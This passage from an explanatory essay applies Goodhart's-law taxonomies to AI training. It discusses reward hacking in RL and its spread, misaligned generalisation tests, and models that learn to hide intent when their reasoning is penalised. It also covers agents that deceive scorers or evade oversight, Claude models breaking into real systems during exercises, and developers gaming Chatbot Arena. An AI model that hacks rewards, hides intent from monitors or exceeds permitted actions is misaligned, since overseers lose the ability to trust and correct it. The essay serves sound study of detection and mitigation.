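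Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with a different model, Llama 3.3, using 103 coding problems with incorrect tests. Misbehaviour rose as the model began to hack, but not in runs where it never learned to. One of their tests checked whether the model, acting as a trading assistant, would frame a colleague for breaking the rules. Inoculation prompting again kept misbehaviour close to the level of models that hadn't learned to hack. A replication by Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting, so its effect may depend on the model or the set-up.

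Jose and Stastny then tried to inoculate a model in advance by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented hacking as acceptable. The model came to describe hacking favourably, even when challenged. But after it learned to hack, it misbehaved more than models that had read no such documents. Documents can change what a model says without changing how it generalises from later training. This is a reason for caution about the o3 experiments, which also used invented documents to change beliefs. Højmark and colleagues measured what their models did as well as what they said, but they can't be sure that the documents changed only the intended belief.

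Hacking does not always lead to wider misbehaviour. The Hacker-Opus researchers found no evidence of research sabotage or self-preservation. OpenAI ran some of the November 2025 tests on o3 and found no misaligned answers, but this result is less informative because o3 had rarely hacked successfully. The difference between Anthropic's two results is harder to explain. Perhaps the later model had firmer habits to begin with, or perhaps training on many environments led it to associate hacking with graded tasks.

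### How developers game a public ranking

The people who build AI models can themselves game a measure. Chatbot Arena ranks models by asking visitors to compare two anonymous answers to a prompt of their choice. A high ranking attracts press coverage and customers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from about two million comparisons and found that a few companies could test several versions of a model in private and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

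Suppose 27 equally good versions each receive a score with a random error whose standard deviation is 10 points. On average, the highest score will be about 20 points too high. If the versions differ in quality, part of the winner's lead is real. Further votes on the same version should gradually correct the error, but Singh and colleagues point out that the ranked version was not guaranteed to be the one the public could use.

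This is best-of-n selection done by a company instead of an algorithm, and it lets the company use ordinary noise to game the measure. Regressional failure would normally affect every company alike, but here it favors whichever one can take the most draws and hide the bad ones.

Companies also received unequal amounts of data from the site. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI got 20.4% of it and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared 29.7%. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test built from similar prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Some of this gain may be useful, because the prompts come from real people, but a model can also learn preferences peculiar to the site's voters.

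Most of the researchers had an interest in the outcome because they worked at Cohere, which had its own models in the ranking. They began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared less often than its rivals. In December 2024, after they raised the matter, the organisers published a policy promising consistent sampling across models, but Singh and colleagues continued to see differences. They accept that private testing has legitimate uses, and propose a public limit, such as three versions at a time, with every score published.

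### Which AI cases are adversarial?

Adversarial failure, as Manheim and Garrabrant define it, requires another agent with its own aims. The companies that picked their best private result clearly meet this condition, but their models need not meet it, because a model can top the ranking without containing any information about the ranking.

Most of the training curves don't meet it either. Selection alone can explain padded answers and stories that include a rewarded word. Small models that rewrite software tests are harder to judge because doing so takes several purposeful steps, but a policy can learn those steps as a routine. Without evidence that the behaviour would change if the model learned of a different measure, "causal" is the safer label.

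The late copy of o3 and the hacking version of gpt-oss-120b count as "adversarial", at least on the tasks tested. When what the grader supposedly rewarded changed, their behaviour changed to match, against the wishes of users or developers. Hacker-Opus also qualifies, but its aim seems to have ended with each task, so it is more like a worker who games today's quota than one who plans a career around the measure. The evidence for Kimi K2.5 is much weaker. The clearest candidates are AI agents that have tried to deceive their scorers or avoid oversight. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports such behaviour in a group of agents that worked together.

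A model can game a measure without valuing reward for its own sake, just as a student who games an exam usually wants a university place rather than the marks themselves. Turner could therefore be right that training rarely makes reward a model's final aim, even if some models game their measures much as people do.

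## Should a failure be classified by its origin or by its later mechanism?

In an exam's first year, the highest-scoring pupils probably owe part of their lead to luck, which is regressional failure. By the tenth year, teachers may have learned which questions come up and started coaching pupils to answer them, which is adversarial failure. If the exam can have only one label, that label may depend on which year we choose to classify.

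A failure whose mechanism changes over time can be classified in at least four ways. Classifying by origin makes the exam's failure permanently regressional, while classifying by the mechanism at work once the measure has matured makes it adversarial. A historian might prefer a dated sequence, such as regressional until year three and adversarial from year four. The fourth way replaces the single label with two attributes: who applies the pressure, and how the link between measure and goal breaks. The link can break through noise, an unfamiliar range or a change in causes, which correspond to regressional, extremal and causal failure. "Adversarial" is then no longer a separate category, because it describes who applies the pressure. In year one, a university applies the pressure by admitting top scorers, and the link breaks through noise. In year ten, teachers apply it, and the link breaks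 because coaching causes high scores without learning.

### UK broad money in 1972, 1978 and 1984

The exam's failure becomes more adversarial with age, but the failure of UK broad money did not.

| | 1972 | 1978 | 1984 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What distorted the figures | Banks competed for large deposits after a reform | Banks arranged loans that created no deposits | Banks competed for savers, and the government sold more debt than it needed to |
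| Who applied the pressure | Authorities removing controls, and banks seeking business | Banks avoiding the corset's penalties | Banks seeking business, and authorities trying to hit a target |
| Channel | Causes | Causes | Causes |
| Single label | Causal | Adversarial | Causal |

This failure is causal by origin, and also causal by its mature mechanism if the measure had matured by 1984 and not before. Both labels leave out the banks' evasion, while someone who thought the measure had matured by 1980 would call the whole case adversarial. The dated sequence keeps all three episodes. Recording the two attributes, channel and actor, also shows that the channel stayed the same while the actors changed. These attributes need dates too, because an undated entry would list authorities and banks together without showing their order.

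Even a single year can be too long to classify under one mechanism. In early 1978 banks built up deposits because they expected the corset to return, which raised sterling M3. Later that year they moved loans off their balance sheets, which lowered it.

### Choosing a remedy

A label is most useful if it helps people choose the right remedy. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) calls regressional failure the easiest kind to beat, because the measure's user can apply Bayes' theorem to discount noisy scores. In the earlier example, a pupil who scored 80 on a noisy exam had an estimated attainment of 70. If another pupil scored 78 on an exam with a quarter of the noise variance, the estimate would be 74.4, so the pupil with the lower score is probably stronger.

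According to *Embedded Agency*, extremal failure is harder to anticipate because the relation between measure and goal can change sharply outside the familiar range. Selecting less strictly helps, since typical cases stay within that range. Manheim's follow-up post, *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, treats both kinds as avoidable mistakes of over-optimisation. Even if noise itself is unavoidable, people can still choose how hard to select on a noisy measure.

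Neither remedy would stop a teacher from coaching. An exam board that still used the exam's original label in year ten would discount high scores for luck and do nothing about the coaching. Labels based on a later mechanism can also go out of date. Officials who relied on the 1978 label in 1984 would have looked for evasion that had ended four years earlier.

The best case for classifying a failure by its origin is that it tells designers what to fix in the next measure. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) similarly argues that the gap between proxy and goal is "a property of the proxy, not the optimizer's intent". It locates reward hacking in the evaluator, which scores the work, rather than in the agents that do it. But Wales had the same eight-minute ambulance target as England, without the star ratings, and had no reported gaming. The remedy can therefore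 be to change the stakes as well as the proxy, and someone who records only the proxy's flaw would miss this.

### Observing the failure and agreeing on it

The origin of a failure is often the hardest part to observe, because few people collect good data before a measure matters. The later mechanism is usually better documented, but nobody can be sure that a measure still in use has finished changing. Dating the stages of a failure requires many years of records, which researchers have for the European car test but not for Hanoi's rat-tail bounty.

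Some mechanisms also leave the same traces, as causal and regressional failure would in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. With two attributes, a classifier who knows that teachers raised the scores, but not how, can fill in one and leave the other blank instead of guessing at a single label. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which classifies failures between AI agents and the people who use or encounter them, similarly recommends that taxonomies built on public incident databases be explicit about which categories the records can support, because those databases are uneven.

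Two people who see the same evidence may choose different labels. *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance* (2026) discusses how AI systems that make financial decisions can imitate the language of good governance without the substance. It calls this regressional failure, but describes a relationship that breaks down outside the training distribution, which Manheim and Garrabrant would call extremal. Writers also disagree about how the categories relate. Gao and colleagues treat causal failure as a generalisation of regressional failure. An appendix to *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* suggests that extremal failure is the generalisation, and that adversarial failure is a special case of causal failure.

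People could also reasonably disagree about how to classify the failure of the money supply in 1972. Economists had estimated the demand for money from years when ceilings limited bank lending. The failure can be seen as extremal because 1972 fell outside those conditions, or as causal because the authorities had changed them.

Detailed records make complete agreement less likely. If two people agree on each attribute 80% of the time, and their disagreements are independent, they will agree on both attributes 64% of the time, and on both at three different dates only 26% of the time. But detailed records also show useful partial agreement that single labels hide. For example, one person may call a failure causal and another adversarial when they agree about how the link broke and differ only about whose aims were behind it.

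### Counting the kinds of failure

The choice of method most affects counts of how common each kind of failure is. Suppose ten measures each run for ten years. In the first three years they fail only through noise, and from year four people game six of them.

| Method of counting | Share that is adversarial |
|---|---|
| By origin | 0% |
| By mechanism in year ten | 60% |
| By years of use | 42% |

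All three figures describe the same history. The last figure comes from six measures with seven gamed years each, out of 100 years of use in total.

Classifying failures by origin would also make almost all of them count as regressional, because every inexact measure contains noise from its first day. The first half of the staging claim would then be true by definition, so no history could test it.

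*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* argues that a taxonomy must fix its unit of classification, because errors, harms and risks are not interchangeable. With proxies, it can be hard to decide where one measure ends and the next begins. According to *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, officials in Hanoi first paid rat catchers for whole corpses. Deliveries soared, but the rat population seemed unaffected, and officials later paid for tails. If the two bounties count as one measure, its first failure may not have involved gaming, but if the tail bounty counts separately, it was gamed almost immediately.

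Where the evidence allows, the best choice is to record both the origin and the later mechanism of a failure, with dates. Readers can work out the origin, the latest mechanism or the number of gamed years from such a record, but they can't reconstruct it from a single label. If there is room for only one label, it should name the mechanism that accounts for most of the gap at a stated date.

### Objections to the taxonomy

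Garrabrant introduced the four categories in a blog post before co-writing the paper with Manheim. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a reply on the same forum, raises three objections.

One objection is that "adversarial" is too broad. On this view, the category is worth having but should be divided further, for example by separating incentives that reward the wrong outcome from those that reward the right outcome but discourage steps towards it. As an example of the second kind, suppose a government takes 10% of a person's income if they earn up to £50,000, and 15% of all of it if they earn more. Someone earning £50,000 keeps £45,000, while someone earning £51,000 keeps £43,350. A large raise would still leave the person earning £50,000 better off, but a small one would leave them worse off, so they may turn it down.

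Manheim and Garrabrant divide the category into agents who change the causes of a measure and agents whose own selection worsens its noise or pushes it to extremes. A teacher who coaches students belongs to the first group. An AI company that privately tests 27 versions of a model and publishes the best score belongs to the second, at least to the extent that the versions differ only by luck. Dividing the category this way amounts to recording how a measure fails separately from who makes it fail.

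*Some Comments* also argues that regressional failure isn't an example of Goodhart's law. Height is an imperfect guide to basketball ability, so a coach who picks the tallest players won't get the best team. But if taller players are better on average throughout the range, height is as good a guide after the coach starts using it as before. *Some Comments* suggests reserving the law for failures that go beyond the unavoidable error of an imperfect measure.

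Manheim responded that the paper explains more clearly how regressional failure relates to the way "tails come apart", meaning that the highest scorers on one measure are often not the highest on another, even when the two are closely correlated. *Some Comments* allows that this could count if the error is larger than people would naively expect. The objection seems right about Goodhart's original sentence, which concerns regularities that collapse. But a user who takes a top score at face value will still be disappointed, so regressional failure belongs in a taxonomy of how proxies mislead people. Excluding it would also change the staging claim, because an early period with only noise would no longer be a stage of failure. The claim would then be only that imperfect measures work until something else goes wrong.

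The remaining objection is that the taxonomy defines regressional and extremal failure statistically but adversarial failure by agents, which makes it hard to show that the categories cover every case without overlapping. *Some Comments* has largely dropped this objection and accepts the mixture as probably the best anyone can do. In response, Manheim conceded that the adversarial category was less clear than the others, and argued that every failure involving several agents is also a kind that a single agent can produce, except that with several agents the cause is conflicting goals or poor coordination. If he is right, that is a strong reason to record the actor and the channel separately.

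El-Mhamdi and Hoang avoid the problem by leaving agents out. They distinguish weak and strong versions of Goodhart's law only by whether further selection stops helping or does harm. Two people with the same data should usually agree on which version applies. But the answer can depend on extreme errors that are too rare to appear in a small sample, and a school authority could not use it to decide whether to write a longer exam or supervise the marking.

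### Classifications that include time

Some accounts of proxy failure specify an order of events. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes two phases of AI training. Reward tracks quality in the first, and strong optimisation breaks that link in the second. The later mechanism in this account is extremal and needs no adversary.

*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* describes a "proxy treadmill", which McCoy and Haig introduced in 2020. Agents find a way to produce the proxy with less effort, the regulator responds by demanding more of it (escalation) or changing what it looks for (elaboration), and the cycle repeats. In early pregnancy, for example, mothers' bodies originally used a hormone as a sign that an embryo was viable. Embryos evolved a hormone that mimics it. Over several rounds, the amount that mothers' bodies required rose enormously,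 and embryos evolved a version that stays in the blood longer.

The treadmill model fits exams better than a single progression from honest to gamed does, because authorities keep replacing exams. But the model starts when agents find a trick, so it can't show whether an honest period came before.

Moldoveanu, in a commentary published with the paper, describes a similar series of moves but emphasises that agents usually know more about the task than the regulator does. Suppose a salesperson earns a quarterly commission of 10% on the first $1 million of sales, 15% on the next million and 20% on anything above that. Sales of $4 million earn $400,000 in commission if they are spread evenly over the year, but $650,000 if they all close in one quarter. The company can set a minimum for each quarter's sales, but the salesperson may then find a way to change when sales count as revenue. This suggests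 that the honest period will be short when the agent understands the measure much better than its designer, as carmakers did when Europe introduced its new emissions test. The published reply is that agents needn't be sophisticated for a proxy to fail, since selection alone can favour whatever scores well.

In another commentary, Watve argues that academic publishing has reached more advanced forms of failure. Journals and researchers both gain from inflated citation counts and so reinforce each other's reliance on them. Publishers outside research profit from journals' prestige. The most advanced form may be the "predatory proxy", in which people mistake the measure for scientific progress itself. Watve gives no dates for these forms, and they could easily develop together, so "advanced" is better read as describing how severe a failure is than when it occurs.

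The paper's response to the commentaries distinguishes *open* failure, in which a proxy is poor for reasons unrelated to anyone's pursuit of it, from *closed* failure, in which pursuing the proxy makes it worse. This comes closest to the staging claim, because a measure could begin with open failure and later develop the closed kind. But the distinction can depend on how people define the goal. The response classifies poor psychological tests as an open failure if they are poor because researchers can't observe the trait directly, but as a closed failure if the goal is to communicate valid findings and competition to publish favours simple scores.

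The response also proposes opposite remedies, because relying more on the proxy may help with an open failure but will tend to make a closed one worse. Relying more on a proxy is sensible when the measure is sound but people apply it too narrowly. It would have been a mistake with sterling M3 in 1984, even though most of that failure was open. People were holding more money without intending to spend it, so officials who relied more on the measure would have raised interest rates to fight inflation that the extra money was not causing.

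## What does the order of failures imply for training AI?

If a model's reward keeps rising while its performance on the real goal falls, its developers can stop training, improve the reward, or find an exploit and remove it. The right choice depends on the kind of failure. Stopping early works when the gap between reward and real performance widens smoothly, but does little if the model was already hacking the reward in the first ten training steps.

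### Stopping early

Karwowski and colleagues derived a rule for when to stop from their geometric picture of training. Developers first estimate the largest angle there could be between the directions of the proxy and the goal. They then stop training when

proxy gain per unit of change in behaviour < sin(largest angle) × length of the proxy

In the earlier twelve-sentence example, the proxy gave one point for an informative sentence and two for a reassuring one, and the goal reversed these weights. The proxy's length is √(1² + 2²), or about 2.24, and the angle is about 37 degrees, so the threshold is about 1.34. While the response has room for more sentences, the proxy gains 2.24 per unit. Once it is full, swapping sentences gains only 0.71 per unit, which is below the threshold, so training stops with the goal score at 16. Developers who believed the angle was at most 15 degrees would have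 set a lower threshold and kept training until the goal score fell to 12.

The rule prevented a fall in every test in which Karwowski and colleagues gave it the right angle, but on average it lost 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. It loses this much because it stops as soon as any goal within the assumed angle could start to fall, even if most such goals would still be rising.

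### Staying close to the starting model

Developers can also subtract a penalty from the reward when the policy departs from the starting model:

reward = proxy score − β × log(probability under the policy / probability under the starting model)

If the policy is 100 times as likely as the starting model to write a response, and β is 0.1, the response loses 0.46 points. This penalty guards against extremal failure, but also discourages good, unusual responses.

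A weak KL penalty does little to prevent overoptimisation. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) set the penalty coefficient β to 0.0001, so a KL divergence of 200 lowered the policy's reward by only 0.02 points, and the policy still overoptimised. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting model, so it worked much like stopping early.

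The KL penalty does little to prevent exploits that the starting model already uses. If an exploit appeared in one in 100 of the starting model's responses, a policy could switch to it entirely and reach a KL divergence of only 4.6 nats. A penalty strict enough to prevent this would also prevent most useful learning.

### Using several reward models

Averaging the scores of several reward models reduces noise if their errors are unrelated. A more cautious method uses the lowest score. Suppose three models give one response 9, 8 and 1, and another 5, 5 and 5. The first has the higher average, but the cautious method selects the second, on which the models agree, because its lowest score is higher.

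Wolf and colleagues found that averaging reward models' scores was no better than using the newest model alone. With larger reward models, both averaging and taking the minimum score improved considerably. Their models came from successive rounds of training, so the study doesn't cleanly test models trained side by side. Developers who combine models also have to run every one on every response, and neither method helps if the models share a mistake, such as a preference for long answers.

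### Removing exploits

An exploit keeps spreading as long as it earns more reward than honest work, so developers have to repair the task or the reward. Jose and Stastny also trained models on a version of their coding problems without the known loopholes. These models did not develop the wider misbehaviour that followed hacking in the original version.

Repairing a training environment removes the reward for hacking, but the model may keep the skill. Beigi and colleagues retrained their model on complete tests, but it went back to hacking within 22 steps when they brought back the incomplete tests. Developers who repair one environment and leave the same flaw in another may therefore gain little.

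They also have to find the exploits first. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trains one model to hack and another, the auditor, to catch it. An auditor trained on either flattery or padded answers was shown an honest response and one hacked in the other way. It picked out the hacked response about 76% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When the training or the test involved cheating on code, the figure was only 55% to 62%. Hacking spread to new kinds more easily than detection did. Training a model to cheat on code raised its rate of flattery from 36% to 59%, although flattery earned no reward. An auditor is therefore least useful against a new kind of exploit.

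### Does retraining the reward model produce a sawtooth?

Retraining a reward model is like replacing an exam. People compare the policy's latest responses, including those that exploit the old reward model, and the new reward model learns to score the exploits lower. If the parallel holds, the gap between reward and goal should shrink with each new reward model and then widen again as the policy adapts.

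Wolf and colleagues tested four rounds of this. In each round, they collected comparisons of the newest policy's responses to 1,000 instructions, trained a new reward model on them, and optimised a policy against it for 6,000 steps. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a larger reward model replaced human judges. The gap reopened in every round once the policy had moved far from its starting point, but it was smaller each time. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero when the KL divergence passed about 200, while in the fourth it stayed positive. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a small gap remained at the end.

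The most successful method trained each reward model on the comparisons from every round so far, so a trick from the first round still lowered the policy's score in the fourth. Part of the benefit may have come from having more data. But the late collapse also disappeared when Wolf and colleagues used only the newest comparisons, so examples of the policy's recent behaviour must have helped too.

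They also restarted the policy from the same model in each round, so it lost what it had learned in the previous one. This method therefore causes the drop in scores at the start of each round, and only the size of the later gap is evidence. When they continued training the previous round's policy, it overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Starting from a blend of old and new policies worked better, but the worst runs still did not recover. Developers who wait until a policy has collapsed before they retrain the reward model may have to discard the policy as well.

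These results come from a small policy (410 million parameters) and a simulated judge that never changed. A more capable policy might find exploits that human judges cannot see, in which case new comparisons would not correct the reward model. Real retraining also requires people to judge new responses in every round.

### Held-out checks during training

Developers can't tell from the reward when progress toward the goal has stopped. A held-out check, like an audit measure in schools, is a second evaluation that gives no reward. Wolf and colleagues ran one every 300 steps, or about 20 times per round, using 2,000 instructions they kept out of training.

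Exploits can spread too quickly for checks that far apart. In the earlier example, an exploit starts in one response in 10,000 and its odds rise by 20% a step, so it reaches 1% of responses after about 25 steps and half after about 50. Checking every ten steps would give at least two checks in that interval, while checking every 50 steps might give none. Each check also needs a large enough sample. If 1% of responses contain an exploit, a check of 100 responses has a 63% chance of including one and a check of 300 has a 95% chance, though somebody still has to recognise it.

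A held-out check becomes less reliable when developers use it to choose between saved copies of a model, because the winner's score is partly luck. The same was true of the privately tested versions on Chatbot Arena. Developers can get a more reliable score by testing the chosen copy once on new questions.

The problem is harder to fix if developers keep changing the training until the held-out score improves. That score then shapes the model much as a reward would, only more slowly, so they need another check to find out whether the model has improved on the actual goal.

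### Penalising what a model writes

A remedy for one phase can make the next phase harder to detect. Models often mention an exploit in their written reasoning, so developers may be tempted to penalise such remarks. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that doing so can lead models to hide their intent and keep hacking. The hack still earns its reward and only the remark loses points, so training favours hacking without mentioning it. Developers then lose the evidence they would use to tell when the exploit began and how it spread.

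They can also apply this pressure by accident. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its graders had been able to read models' reasoning during training. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* notes that a similar error at Anthropic affected 8% of training episodes for three models. Redwood's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that this error went unnoticed for a long time and that a smaller one had already affected one of the three models, Claude Opus 4.6.

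OpenAI found that access to the models' reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and that the reasoning remained about as useful for monitoring. Redwood Research considers this moderately strong evidence that the training did little damage, but points out that this evidence could miss rare effects. Suppose a model mentions a dangerous aim in 0.1% of the responses these graders see, and they score 1.5% of all responses. Only 15 responses in a million would lose points for mentioning it. That is too few to affect an average, but in a very large training run it might be enough to teach the model to stop mentioning the aim. Redwood puts the chance that something like this happened at roughly 3%.

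### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting is meant to limit what a model learns from exploits that survive in training. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned a model on coding solutions that passed a visible test but failed others. They added an instruction to each training prompt asking for this kind of solution, and left it out when they tested the model. The model hacked less than one trained on the same solutions without the instruction, and solved more problems correctly. A plausible explanation is that the instruction already makes the model more likely to produce the hack, so training does less to change how the model behaves without the instruction.

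The method also worked against flattery, rude replies and a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. Instructions that brought out the unwanted behaviour most strongly before training usually worked best, which gives developers a way to choose them. But the results could depend on a single word. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced flattery much more than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

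Wichers and colleagues used the method with imitation learning, but it has also worked in reinforcement learning. In *Countdown-Code*, two small models exploited a loophole almost every time during training, when the prompt hinted at it, and almost never once the hint was removed. However, a model that nearly always takes the loophole probably learns little about solving the problem honestly. Developers also can't treat frequent hacking during training as a warning when their own prompts encourage it.

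The unwanted behaviour may only be hidden. Tan and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, trained models on insecure code with an inoculating instruction. The models behaved well by default, but misbehaved when told "You are evil", and to some extent when told only that they wrote insecure code. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that harmless instructions could also trigger misbehaviour if they resembled the inoculating one, even if they meant the opposite.

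Dubiński and colleagues found the same weakness in two simpler remedies. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversations. The model then gave almost no harmful answers to standard questions, but 22% of its answers were harmful when it was prompted to use a code template. Fine-tuning on up to 10,000 good examples after the bad ones left a similar trigger. The effect of inoculation was weaker but still present when models learned from their own responses or from examples that included reasoning, which is closer to how developers use reinforcement learning. Held-out checks should therefore include prompts that resemble the training tasks, because ordinary questions may not reveal the problem.

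Newer versions are meant to reduce these side effects. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) gives the instruction only with suspect examples and pairs clean ones with varied ordinary prompts. This preserved more of the wanted behaviour, but developers need to know which examples are suspect. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) replaces an ordinary sentence with a specially trained token. On one set of coding problems, the rate of unwanted behaviour ranged from 0.04 to 0.14 across four tokens trained in the same way, and there was no reliable way to pick the best one in advance.

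Inoculation can also make models learn to hack sooner. Jose and Stastny's invented documents, which presented hacking as acceptable, had this effect, and the models learned to hack within 10 to 15 steps in nearly every run.

### What laboratories reported doing in 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (2026) describes a search for reward hacking in the final phase of reinforcement learning. Anthropic used an earlier model to summarise about 1.5 million training episodes, and Claude models read about 400 transcripts in full. The clearest problem was that Opus 5 gave confident answers that its reasoning did not support, sometimes after guessing what the grader wanted. Anthropic also tried to keep its alignment tests separate from training, mostly by using different tools, prompts and scenarios.

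Separate tests can still miss a failure that nobody thought to test for. In four incidents, Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises that were supposed to be simulated. Anthropic acknowledged that it had no warning of misbehaviour this severe from its pre-release audits. It had never tested models on an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the targets were real.

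Anthropic then examined whether training had caused one of the faults, a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justified continuing. It found examples in training transcripts, but they did not become more common during training. This is evidence that the tasks were not directly rewarding the fault. It doesn't show where the fault came from, and training could have kept it at a steady level.

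In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic reports that it paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It built a monitor for them and modified it so that models would have no incentive to evade it. Most training had resumed by then, but some environments still needed manual review. Anthropic told Axios that the pauses also gave it time to make its isolated test systems more secure (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026).

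OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which OpenAI suspended internal access to a model built for long tasks after it failed in ways that existing tests had not covered. The company turned those failures into new tests and began monitoring whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's newer monitoring tools alert staff within 30 minutes and pause the activity if they can't resolve the alert in that time.

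### What a training team could record

| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Rate of each known exploit before training | Whether there was an honest period at all |
| Proxy and held-out scores at the same steps | When the gap opened, and when the goal peaked |
| First attempt and first success for each exploit | Whether hacking began before it started to pay |
| Share of responses using each exploit, at every check | How fast it spread |
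| Dates of changes to tasks, rewards and prompts | Whether a jump followed a change by the developers |
| Decisions based on each held-out check | Whether the check is still independent |
| What graders could see | Whether training might have hidden evidence |

In Beigi and colleagues' run, such a record would show an exploit at step 40, a peak in the held-out score near step 100 and sustained hacking near step 164. Developers who knew only the last of these steps might have stopped training at step 150, when performance was already falling. If they had known all three steps, they could have repaired the tests soon after step 40.

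To tell whether an exploit is causal or adversarial, developers would also need to know whether the model's behaviour depends on what it believes about its grader. They could run Højmark and colleagues' paired-document test on copies of the model saved at different training steps.

Developers will not recognise every exploit when it first appears, so they should also keep transcripts and saved copies of the model. Anthropic discovered one of its four incidents, which had happened in January, only when it went back through old transcripts in August 2026.
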